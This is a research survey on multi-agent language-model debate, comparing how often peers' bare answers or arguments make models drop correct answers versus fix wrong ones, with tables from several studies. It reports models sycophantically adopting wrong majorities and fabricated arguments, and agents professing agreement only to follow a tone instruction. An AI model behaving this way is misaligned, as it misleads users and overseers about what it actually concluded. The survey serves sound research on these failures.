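Of the 3,277 GPT-4o pairs that were stable in private, 1,466 began with a correct answer and 1,811 with a wrong one. Bare answers from peers led the model to abandon 295 of the correct answers (20.1%) and correct 349 of the wrong ones (19.3%). At these rates, peers seem about as likely to make the model abandon a correct answer as to make it correct a wrong one.

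However, 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer whose answer they could adopt. Among the 920 that did, the repair rate was 37.9%. By contrast, a correct agent in this experiment always has at least one wrong peer on a question that divides the panel.

Correct agents also had more support from their peers. Three of the four peers agreed with the agent in 52% of the cases where it was correct, but in only 29% of the cases where it was wrong and at least one peer was correct. To control for this, Hao and colleagues compared agents with the same number of supporters. The table gives their rates and the counts calculated from those rates.

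| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Correct agents lost, bare answers | Wrong agents repaired, bare answers | Correct agents lost, full reasoning | Wrong agents repaired, full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67 of 98 (68.4%) | 107 of 178 (60.1%) | 94 of 98 (95.9%) | 135 of 178 (75.8%) |
| 1 | 99 of 238 (41.6%) | 105 of 219 (47.9%) | 146 of 238 (61.3%) | 160 of 219 (73.1%) |
| 2 | 81 of 362 (22.4%) | 86 of 253 (34.0%) | 90 of 362 (24.9%) | 110 of 253 (43.5%) |
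| 3 | 48 of 768 (6.3%) | 51 of 270 (18.9%) | 50 of 768 (6.5%) | 40 of 270 (14.8%) |

The researchers then applied both sets of rates to the same mix of support, which removes the advantage that correct agents get from having more agents agree with them. The standardised rates are about 24% for losses and 33% for repairs with bare answers, and about 32% and 40% with full reasoning. So when support is equal and a correct answer is available, agents are somewhat more likely to repair a wrong answer than to lose a correct one.

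Agents with no supporters, including every correct agent that stands alone, are the exception. A correct agent without supporters was more likely to switch to a wrong answer than a wrong one was to switch to the correct answer. When it read its peers' reasoning, it switched in 94 of 98 cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because any wrong peer answer can mislead a correct agent while only the correct answer can fix a wrong one. The sample is also small, but neither caveat easily explains a rate this high. These were also the steadier agents, since the table excludes those that had already changed their answer in private revision.

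The full-reasoning columns total 380 losses and 445 repairs, a net gain of 65, compared with 54 for bare answers. Full reasoning therefore moved more agents in both directions but hardly changed the net gain.

This is consistent with the net loss of 20 among agents that moved only when shown reasoning, because the sorting checks bare answers first and so never counts an agent as saved by reasoning. At least 81 of the 295 correct agents that followed a bare answer did not follow a wrong peer when they also saw the reasoning. (Of the 380 losses with full reasoning, 166 came from agents that had kept their answer in the bare-answer run, which leaves at most 214 lost both times.) The reasoning may have exposed a peer's mistake, or the agents may have just answered differently on another attempt.

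Another experiment changed the peers' answers directly. Hao and colleagues chose 250 questions and, for each, one agent that had started with a wrong answer and kept it in private revision. They showed each agent four invented panels of four peers, showing only the peers' answers. In the first panel, three peers gave the same wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer. In the second, the fourth peer gave the correct answer instead. The third and fourth panels had two and three correct peers, respectively.

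The agents' final accuracy rose with each additional correct peer, from 5.6% with none to 89.2% with three. The peers gave no reasons, so these agents could not have been following an argument, although seeing a bare answer may have prompted some of them to check an option they had dismissed. Wrong agents on real panels rarely have so many correct peers. In the main experiment, only 11.3% of the stable wrong agents had a majority of correct peers.

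Across the 1,040 disputed questions, the average agent's accuracy was 36.9% at round 0, 42.2% after private revision and 45.9% after reading the peers' reasoning. Private revision alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the extra gain individual agents made from reading their peers' reasoning did not make the panel's vote more accurate.

### How a wrong answer is presented

If agents change their answers when shown reasoning but not when shown a bare answer, they might be responding to the content of the argument or only to its appearance. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer that always promoted the same wrong answer to a given question in one of four ways: it gave the answer alone, asserted that the answer was correct, added generic text, or added a wrong argument written for that question. The generic text sounded like an argument but had no substance, such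 as a claim that the option fits the overall context and that there is no clear reason to exclude it. The question-specific arguments were much more plausible. In a medical case, one cited the patient's actual symptoms to support the wrong diagnosis.

The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, out of 500 cases.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
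| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong argument for that question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted a peer's wrong answer most often when it came with a specific wrong argument. Adoption was higher than with generic text by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. The effect of generic text varied by model. Compared with a simple assertion, it raised adoption by 13.4 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 for DeepSeek and made almost no difference for Qwen. DeepSeek may have treated generic text as a sign that the peer had no good reason for its answer.

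The generic text was also about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Some of the extra effect could come from length or polish rather than the quality of the argument.

These rates also aren't typical of debates. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to give up a correct answer after reading its peers' reasoning. The prompt also presented the correct answer as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, but GPT-4o had actually given that answer in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, it had originally given the same wrong answer that the peer was promoting. It was therefore easier to sway than a model that had really found the correct answer. Still, the peer made a large difference, because in a similar test without one, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer only 8.2% of the time.

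Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, then showed each model three anonymous peers giving a wrong answer and one giving the correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. Most of these questions were probably easy for both models, and an agent's readiness to yield seems to depend heavily on how hard it finds the question.

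The June version of the paper had made a stronger claim, reporting that empty reasoning led 20–39% of "resistant" agents to adopt an error. These agents had kept a correct answer both in private and after seeing a wrong answer without reasoning. But in a retest of one group of 145 such cases, with new calls and somewhat different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 45.5% of the time even when it came without reasoning, so resisting once was a poor predictor of resisting again. Adding generic text to the wrong answer raised that rate by only 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance, while a specific wrong argument raised it by another 22.1.

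### When there is no peer to follow

Even when an answer given without reasoning sways an agent, the cause may not be social pressure. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. In one version, the lines were attributed to no one.

| What came before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
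| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of a wrong answer, labelled "Person 1" and so on | 57.4% |
| Six assertions of a wrong answer, no author | 66.5% |
| Six assertions of a wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models lost more correct answers when the lines were anonymous than when the same lines carried a person's label, so the effect didn't depend on having someone to conform to. Inserting text that looked like an answer wasn't enough either, since the models lost only 15.2% of their correct answers when the lines gave an option that didn't exist. When the lines gave the correct answer, also anonymously, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers.

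The neutral reminders show that any extra text can have some effect, so *The Cost of Consensus* included a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated questions. One model did better on difficult arithmetic with this unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than in a real debate (58.8%).

Hu and Qu's figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real debate. Their models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and had to choose an option without working through the problem. All six lines also supported whichever wrong option the model had found most likely. But the results make it harder to attribute the effect of bare answers to deference to peers, because an agent that follows three peers who write "12" might also have followed a page with "12" printed on it three times.

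### What "conformity" and "persuasion" say about a model

Hao and colleagues' categories record which information was enough to change an answer. Everyday words for these categories, such as "conformity" and "persuasion", also suggest something about whether the agent believes its new answer. A person who conforms may privately disagree, while a person who is persuaded has weighed an argument and accepted it. Some researchers have looked inside models for signs of either.

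*Who Convinced Whom?* tested whether agents reach a new answer by reasoning about what they have read. The researchers took cases in which an agent changed its answer, went back to the point where it had read its peers' messages but written nothing, and forced it to answer immediately. On Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes made during debate, compared with 22.3% of those made in private revision. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, the new answer was already the most likely one before the agent wrote its explanation for changing.

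The agents were still influenced by their peers' arguments. When the researchers removed either the answers or the reasoning from the peers' messages to Qwen, they found that the reasoning accounted for about 69% of the pull towards the peer's answer. It is fair to call this "persuasion" if the word means only that the argument influenced the agent's answer. The agent may not have checked the argument, and its own written reasoning is weak evidence that it did.

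Ni and Zou looked for the opposite, a model that adopts the majority's answer while its internal state still contains a step towards its own. They used two-step questions, such as naming the country where a person was born, for which a model may first identify the city. Nobody mentioned the city in the conversation. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it is close to producing, to check whether the city was present in that state when the model gave its peers' wrong answer.

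In models that had given in, the unmentioned fact behind the original answer appeared among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated fact did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 24 for Gemma-4-E4B. It was only 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose to 25 when the researchers hid Llama's earlier answer. Artificially strengthening the unmentioned fact sometimes brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models, so the fact was still usable there. This had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

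A model can represent a city without believing anything about it, and it can work the city out afresh from the question while producing a different answer. Detecting the correct city therefore doesn't show that these agents still believed it was the answer. A missing signal is even harder to interpret. When Ni and Zou ordered the models to give a wrong answer, the signal for the original fact nearly vanished in three of the four, although nobody had tried to persuade them. A weak signal like Llama's therefore can't show that an agent was persuaded.

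Agents' statements are also a poor guide to whether they have been persuaded. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents reported strong agreement with a peer in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile, yet they rarely changed their chosen option. Agents that say a peer has convinced them may just be following an instruction about tone.

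## Whether a majority misleads more than it corrects

In the 1950s, the social psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real participant among six to eight actors and asked everyone to say which of three lines matched a reference line. On the critical trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Asch described the results in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of these trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Franzen and Mader's own replication found 33%, and 25% when correct answers earned money. According to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*, 76% of Asch's participants gave in at least once, although people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Because people made so few mistakes alone, a majority had almost no mistakes to correct, and Asch could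 measure only the harm. Language models get many questions wrong on their own, so researchers can measure both how often a majority corrects them and how often it misleads them.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) made an early systematic attempt to test this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning and language tasks. Each model first answered alone, then in separate runs after six invented participants had answered. In some runs all six gave the correct answer, and in others all six gave the same wrong one. The participants gave no reasons, and the model did not see its own earlier answer.

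| Model | Accuracy alone | With six correct peers | With six wrong peers | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 90.0% | 11.0% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 85.1% | 24.1% | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.4% | 90.4% | 26.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
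| Gemma-2-27B | 62.4% | 86.4% | 39.5% | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1% | 45.4% | 73.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 67.9% | 77.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 84.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 74.1% | 75.1% | 71.6% | 29.0% | 10.0% |

For 11 of the 12 models, the repair rate with six correct peers was higher than the loss rate with six wrong ones. GPT-4o's repair rate was more than twice its loss rate. Its accuracy still fell more with wrong peers (15.5 points) than it rose with correct ones (12.6 points), because it had far more correct answers to lose. Both rates include answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway, since the models picked their words partly at random.

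A low loss rate doesn't show that a model weighs its peers' answers sensibly. Llama-3.1-70B, which looks like the most independent model in the table, often went against its peers even when they were right. Its accuracy rose when all six peers were wrong and fell when all six were right. On one two-option task, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, it scored 96.7% with six wrong peers and 8.3% with six correct ones. The figures in the table imply that it lost about 36% of its correct answers with six correct peers, four times as many as with six wrong ones.

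Weng and colleagues also gave the peers a track record on five earlier questions. When six peers that had been right on all five then gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its correct answers, up from 24.4% without the record. When the peers had been wrong on all five and then gave the correct answer, GPT-4o still lost 26.6% of its correct answers. Agents in the standard debate protocol have no such record.

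### Six peers against a model's own answer

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, read the bare answers of six invented peers, and answered again with its first answer still in view.

The researchers compared unanimous panels with a mixed panel in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers lost and of wrong answers corrected, with the change in percentage points.

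| Model | Lost: mixed peers | Lost: six wrong peers | Rise | Repaired: mixed peers | Repaired: six correct peers | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 91.4 | 55.6% | 98.2% | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 9.6 | 24.4% | 39.9% | 15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 7.9 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 61.8 | 44.0% | 59.0% | 15.0 |
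| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 47.3 | 32.7% | 51.5% | 18.8 |

Overall, losses rose by 47.3 points and repairs by 18.8. In Qu and colleagues' regression, six wrong peers multiplied the odds of a loss by 28.5, and six correct peers multiplied the odds of a repair by 5.2. The researchers call the first effect five times larger, but it is about twice as large on the logarithmic scale where the regression adds effects (3.35 against 1.65).

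The four models behind the average behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. For Mistral-7B, repairs rose more than losses, the reverse of the headline result. Mistral-7B was also unstable, changing 44.3% of its answers even when all six peers answered that they were unsure.

Gemma-2-9B rarely adopted a unanimous answer, whether correct or wrong, but it still changed many of its answers. When all six peers gave the correct answer, it changed 30.6% of its answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Because wrong answers were only some of its answers, corrections account for at most 5 of those 30.6 percentage points. Unless the published table contains an error, at least five in six of Gemma's changes ended on an answer that no peer had given.

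Asking the models to think step by step reduced the loss of correct answers to six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, and the repair of wrong answers by six correct peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. Asking them to reflect after their second answer reduced the two rates to 41.2% and 33.4%. These averages include runs in which one peer had an authority label such as "team leader", which made little difference when the peers were unanimous. Each method reduced both rates by roughly two fifths, so neither helped the models tell good advice from bad. Weng and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to double-check also lowered both rates.

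A model that reasons step by step can still see its first argument, and a wrong argument can make it hold on to a wrong answer. With six correct peers, the models kept their initial wrong answer 50.3% of the time when they reasoned step by step and 27.4% when they didn't. Agents in an ordinary debate also see their own earlier reasoning, so the step-by-step results are probably closer to what happens there than the headline figures are.

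### How much of the imbalance comes from the design

The mixed panel is not a neutral baseline. The correct answer has three votes in it and no wrong answer has more than one, so the panel already encourages correct models to stay and wrong models to move. That lowers the starting rate for losses and raises the one for repairs. The headline gap of 28.5 points splits into two parts:

> (62.9 − 15.6) − (51.5 − 32.7) = (62.9 − 51.5) + (32.7 − 15.6) = 11.4 + 17.1

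The difference between the unanimous panels accounts for only 11.4 points, and the baseline accounts for the other 17.1. Some of that difference might remain with a neutral baseline, because models may be less attached to their wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-7B's results show how much this can matter. It changed only 7.4% of its answers when all six peers were unsure. If it kept nearly all its correct answers when six peers confirmed them, then about 46% of its first answers were wrong. In that case, with unsure peers, it lost at most 14% of its correct answers and corrected at most 16% of its wrong ones. Measured against those rates, unanimous peers raised both by at least 80 percentage points, and most of the imbalance disappears.

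Baselines can't explain the whole difference, however. In the other three models, even before subtracting baselines, the share of correct answers that six wrong peers overturned was larger than the share of wrong answers that six correct peers fixed.

Qu and colleagues suggest that difficulty may be part of the reason, since the questions a model misses at first are likely to be harder. Their follow-up partly tests this by comparing how the two kinds of panel affected initially wrong answers. Six correct peers moved 52.7% of them to the correct answer, and six wrong peers moved 56.8% to the peers' wrong answer. The difference is only 4 points when the questions are the same, but this may be an underestimate. The researchers drew the peers' wrong answer at random, so the model could already have given that answer and would not need to switch.

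Qu and colleagues also point out that the peers in their panels gave no reasons, which could make it harder for a model to correct a wrong answer. But in Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o experiment, adding reasons increased the loss of correct answers and the correction of wrong ones about equally. Qu and colleagues also chose the peers' wrong answers at random, which probably makes their panels less misleading than real ones, since copies of one model tend to share the wrong answers that model is most likely to give.

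### Wrong majorities in live debates

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), the peers were real agents that gave their reasons. The agents solved logic puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Most panels had three agents, often different models. They debated one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent gave a new solution to the whole puzzle.

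For every model, agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended correct 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its panels. In a panel of three, an agent in a wrong majority has at least one peer who shares its mistake and at most one who can correct it. A correct minority therefore usually failed to persuade the majority, and how often it succeeded depended heavily on the model it had to persuade.

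They don't show whether majorities mislead more than they correct. For that, one has to look at agents in the minority. Wu and colleagues found that agents kept a correct minority answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, and interpreted this as a bias towards the agent's initial position. That finding is compatible with either direction. If k is the share of correct minority agents that keep their answer and c is the share of wrong minority agents that are corrected, then:

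> the majority corrects at a higher rate than it misleads if c > 1 − k

Here k is the share of correct agents that the majority does not mislead, and c is the share of wrong agents that it corrects. If k is 80% and c is 50%, the majority misleads 20% of correct agents and corrects 50% of wrong ones. If k is 40% and c is 30%, it misleads 60% of correct agents and corrects 30% of wrong ones. Since k is greater than c in both cases, knowing that k is greater does not show whether the majority misleads a larger share of agents than it corrects.

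Overturning a wrong majority was relatively rare, but of all the tracked changes, it had the strongest positive association with final accuracy, especially in larger puzzles. Part of this association may not be causal, because panels of capable agents probably overturn more wrong majorities and also do better in other ways.

Overall, accuracy rose during the debates. The average agent solved 35.3% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 77.1% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the figures were 22.7% and 44.9%. But each agent made a new attempt after every character, and the experiment had no comparison in which agents revised their answers alone, so the influence of peers may explain only part of the gain.

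Wu and colleagues also report that agents ended up correct more than 90% of the time when they followed sound arguments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because another model judged whether the arguments were sound, and its prompt included the correct solution. That made the model more likely to count an argument for the correct answer as sound.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the results for bare answers. The last two rows cover the agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment that had kept their answer when revising privately. The final row averages agents with one, two or three supporters, using the same mix of support for both rates.

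| Study and model | Peers | Own first answer in view | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o | Six, unanimous | No | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| Weng and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Six, unanimous | No | 60.9% | 79.4% |
| Weng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Six, unanimous | No | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Qu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Six, unanimous | Yes | 18.4% | 5.0% |
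| Qu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Six, unanimous | Yes | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o, no supporters | Four, real answers | Yes | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o, some supporters | Four, real answers | Yes | 18.6% | 29.6% |

Differences in support explain much of the apparent conflict between Qu and colleagues' results and those of Hao and colleagues. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, every model that faced a unanimous panel either stood alone or already agreed with everyone. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, losses also exceeded repairs among agents standing alone, but those agents made up only 11.6% of the support-equalised average, in which repairs exceeded losses.

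Whether losses outnumber repairs therefore depends on how many agents have no other agent agreeing with them. At Hao and colleagues' rates, losses would outnumber repairs if more than about 57% of agents were alone and saw only the others' answers, or more than about 38% if they also saw the reasoning. This matters when only one agent is correct, because that agent is alone by definition.

Being the only dissenter can't be the whole explanation, because Weng and colleagues' models also faced unanimous peers, and most of them corrected more wrong answers than they lost right ones. One difference is whether the model could see its first answer. Gemma-2-9B readily followed its peers when it couldn't see that answer, but hardly ever did when it could. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, and did so again when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer. The prompts, questions and randomness settings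 also differed, so these comparisons are only weak evidence about the cause.

The choice of questions also has a large effect. When one of its four peers supported its correct answer, GPT-4o lost that answer about eight times as often on questions that had divided its copies as it did in Hao and colleagues' separate test, which used mostly easier questions.

When every agent in a panel is a copy of the same model, a lone correct agent may also have been lucky. If four other copies answered differently, the model probably gets that question wrong most of the time. The agent is likely to give up its correct answer more easily than one the model gives on nearly every attempt. Invented peers don't create this problem, because their answers aren't evidence of what the model would usually say.

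The number of options also matters. Any change from a correct answer is a loss, but a change from a wrong answer is certain to be a repair only with two options. About 43% of BenchForm's questions come from tasks with two options, so random changes there produce more repairs than on questions with many options, such as those in MMLU-Pro.

Finally, larger models may be better at distinguishing correct majorities from incorrect ones. In BenchForm, the repair rate exceeded the loss rate by 19 to 37 points in most of the larger models, and by 18.5 points or less in the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B was an exception among the larger models, with a gap of 3 points. Qu and colleagues tested only models of the smaller size.

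In live panels, researchers don't control how often each situation arises. Li and colleagues also counted repairs at the panel level. Such a repair requires a correct answer to spread from a minority or emerge during the debate, so it doesn't measure how strongly a majority influences one agent.

### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would compare losses and repairs on the same questions. Researchers could ask a model each question many times without peers and keep those where it gives the correct answer and one particular wrong answer about equally often. They would then take attempts that ended in either of these answers and show the model a majority for the other. The size of that majority and the number of peers agreeing with the model would be the same whether the model's answer was correct or wrong.

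This would equalise difficulty, plausibility and support. Having the model revise each starting answer privately would show how many answers change without peers. The researchers could also vary whether the model sees its first answer and whether the peers give reasons. Those reasons could be arguments the model wrote on other attempts.

When peers give only their answers, losses and repairs should be about equal, because the model has no clear preference between the two answers. If losses were still higher, Qu and colleagues' conclusion would hold without relying on their baseline or harder questions. If repairs exceeded losses only when peers gave reasons, that would be good evidence that the model can recognise a sound argument. If losses exceeded repairs instead, the model's wrong arguments would be more persuasive than its correct ones.

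The researchers could then repeat the test on questions that the model usually gets wrong, because when only one agent in a homogeneous panel is correct, the question tends to be of this kind. They should include current models, since those in the table above all date from 2024.

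## How weaker or persistent peers pull down better agents

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority of them can easily be wrong together. Different models get different questions wrong, so mixing them could let each catch the others' errors. But a mixed panel usually contains better and worse agents, and the standard prompt doesn't identify which are which. A weak model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so a strong agent that is willing to revise its answer will sometimes switch to the weak one's.

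The agents' self-rated confidence doesn't seem to help much. When Wu and colleagues let agents see one another's ratings, it did little to improve accuracy.

### Ten panels built from three models

Wynn and colleagues built ten debate panels from three models of very different ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Each panel debated 100 random questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds. No agent had instructions to mislead the others.

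The table shows the accuracy of the initial and final votes, with the change in points.

| Panel | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 (−0.8) | 81.4 → 82.2 (+0.8) | 94.0 → 94.4 (+0.4) |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 (−4.4) | 61.6 → 57.8 (−3.8) | 87.6 → 84.2 (−3.4) |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 (−5.0) | 33.6 → 24.4 (−9.2) | 43.6 → 46.4 (+2.8) |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 (−0.8) | 82.6 → 81.0 (−1.6) | 93.6 → 94.6 (+1.0) |
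| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 (−1.8) | 65.0 → 68.0 (+3.0) | 88.4 → 92.8 (+4.4) |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 (−2.2) | 82.8 → 80.8 (−2.0) | 93.4 → 93.0 (−0.4) |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 (−3.0) | 65.8 → 58.8 (−7.0) | 90.2 → 87.8 (−2.4) |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 (−8.0) | 51.8 → 43.6 (−8.2) | 82.6 → 75.8 (−6.8) |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 (−6.6) | 40.0 → 28.0 (−12.0) | 61.0 → 64.8 (+3.8) |
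| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 (−1.2) | 57.8 → 63.4 (+5.6) | 86.8 → 90.2 (+3.4) |

Accuracy fell in all ten panels on CommonSenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are small relative to the standard errors, which range from 0.7 to 3.9 points. If the two votes are treated as independent, only seven of the 30 changes exceed twice their combined standard error. Five of those are falls, all in panels that include Mistral, and two are gains on GSM8K. None of the CommonSenseQA falls exceeds that threshold individually, but a fall in all ten panels is hard to attribute to chance. The threshold is probably too strict, because both votes are on the same questions.

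Three Llama agents lost 3.4 to 4.4 points with no weaker model present, so mixing models doesn't explain all of the damage. Replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss, to between 6.8 and 8.2 points. Replacing one of three GPT agents with Mistral caused much smaller losses, of 0.4 to 2.2 points. The harm from a weak peer therefore seems to depend on which models it debates with.

Some of the harm also comes from the vote. On MMLU, the panel of one GPT and two Mistrals ended 23.8 points below what GPT scored alone. The initial vote accounted for 16.8 of those points, because the weaker agents could outvote GPT before any of them had read the others' answers, and debate accounted for the other 7.0.

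Debate worked as intended on GSM8K, where a group of one GPT and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8%, almost GPT's own 93.2%. An agent can check a peer's arithmetic line by line, but many CommonSenseQA questions give it little to check. One question is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart", and an agent can easily write a fluent argument for either.

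GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B date from July 2024 and this version of Mistral-7B from December 2023, so the sizes of these losses are weak evidence of how much current models would lose.

### Which agents give way

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. Most agents that started with a wrong answer stayed wrong, and agents switched from correct to wrong answers more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, and less likely as more peers did.

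These are raw counts with no private control, but they are consistent with Hao and colleagues, who used one and found that an agent with a correct answer is most likely to abandon it when no other agent shares it.

Correct-to-wrong flips made up a larger share of answers in the second round than in the first, so some agents that had held out once gave in when the disagreement continued. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that most collapses start in round 1, because they recorded the round in which the majority first became wrong, and agents can keep flipping after that.

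On GSM8K, Llama gave up correct answers far more often than GPT or Mistral did. That might help explain why two Llamas lost 6.8 points there after Mistral joined them, even though Mistral alone could solve only about a third of the problems. Accuracy would fall if the Llamas gave in to Mistral's wrong answers and Mistral stuck to them. However, the flip data cover only correct answers, so they don't show whether Mistral held its wrong answers as firmly as its correct ones.

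Promising agents a payoff for correct answers doesn't tell them which answer is correct. When Wynn and colleagues did this, agents didn't become significantly firmer in their answers, no matter how many peers agreed with them.

Agents can be swayed even when the prompt contains the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, small models judged whether a student's solution was correct, and the reference answer stayed in the prompt throughout the debate. Incorrect peers still swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of initially split cases. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked each agent to look for errors in every judgement, including its own.

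The best mixed panel in that study combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker models and scored 84.52%. Alone, Qwen3-4B scored 87.81% and the second-best member scored 85.96%, both higher than the panel. The study doesn't report the panel's initial vote, so the weak third member may have lowered the score partly through its vote alone.

### Why the agent that won't move wins

Return to the fence with 13 posts. A and B start with 13, and C starts with 12 and never changes its answer. Suppose that A and B each have a 20% chance of switching to 12 in any round, and that neither switches back. The correct majority survives a round only if both hold firm:

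> chance of surviving one round = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
>
> chance of surviving two rounds = 0.64 × 0.64 = 41%
>
> chance of surviving five rounds = 0.64⁵ = 11%

C can win the others over without a good argument if they have some chance of yielding in each round and there are enough rounds for that chance to add up. In reality, the second agent would probably yield faster than the first, because by then it would be alone in disagreeing with C.

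This calculation doesn't depend on 13 being correct. If C held 13 and the others held 12, the same numbers would give a 59% chance of a correction within two rounds. With enough rounds, the panel always ends up with C's answer, so its accuracy on disputed questions equals C's. Persistence helps a panel only if agents are less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones.

Yao and colleagues varied how readily agents yield in five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Their collapse rates use a broad definition that counts even a two-to-one final vote for the correct answer as a collapse. Before any attempt to control the agents' behaviour, Qwen alone scored 66.5% on MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on CommonSenseQA, and Llama alone scored 62.9% and 85.0%.

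| Panel | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro collapse rate | CommonSenseQA accuracy | CommonSenseQA collapse rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 Qwen | 66.6% | 62.7% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| 2 Llama | 62.0% | 62.1% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 65.8% | 55.3% | 81.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 Qwen | 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| 3 Llama | 65.2% | 36.6% | 84.5% | 49.4% |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 73.0% | 27.5% | 85.9% | 43.3% |
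| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 70.4% | 33.3% | 84.9% | 51.6% |

The researchers take the lower rates in panels of three as a sign that larger groups resist sycophancy better. A simpler explanation is that a divided panel of three, unlike a divided pair, can start with a correct majority.

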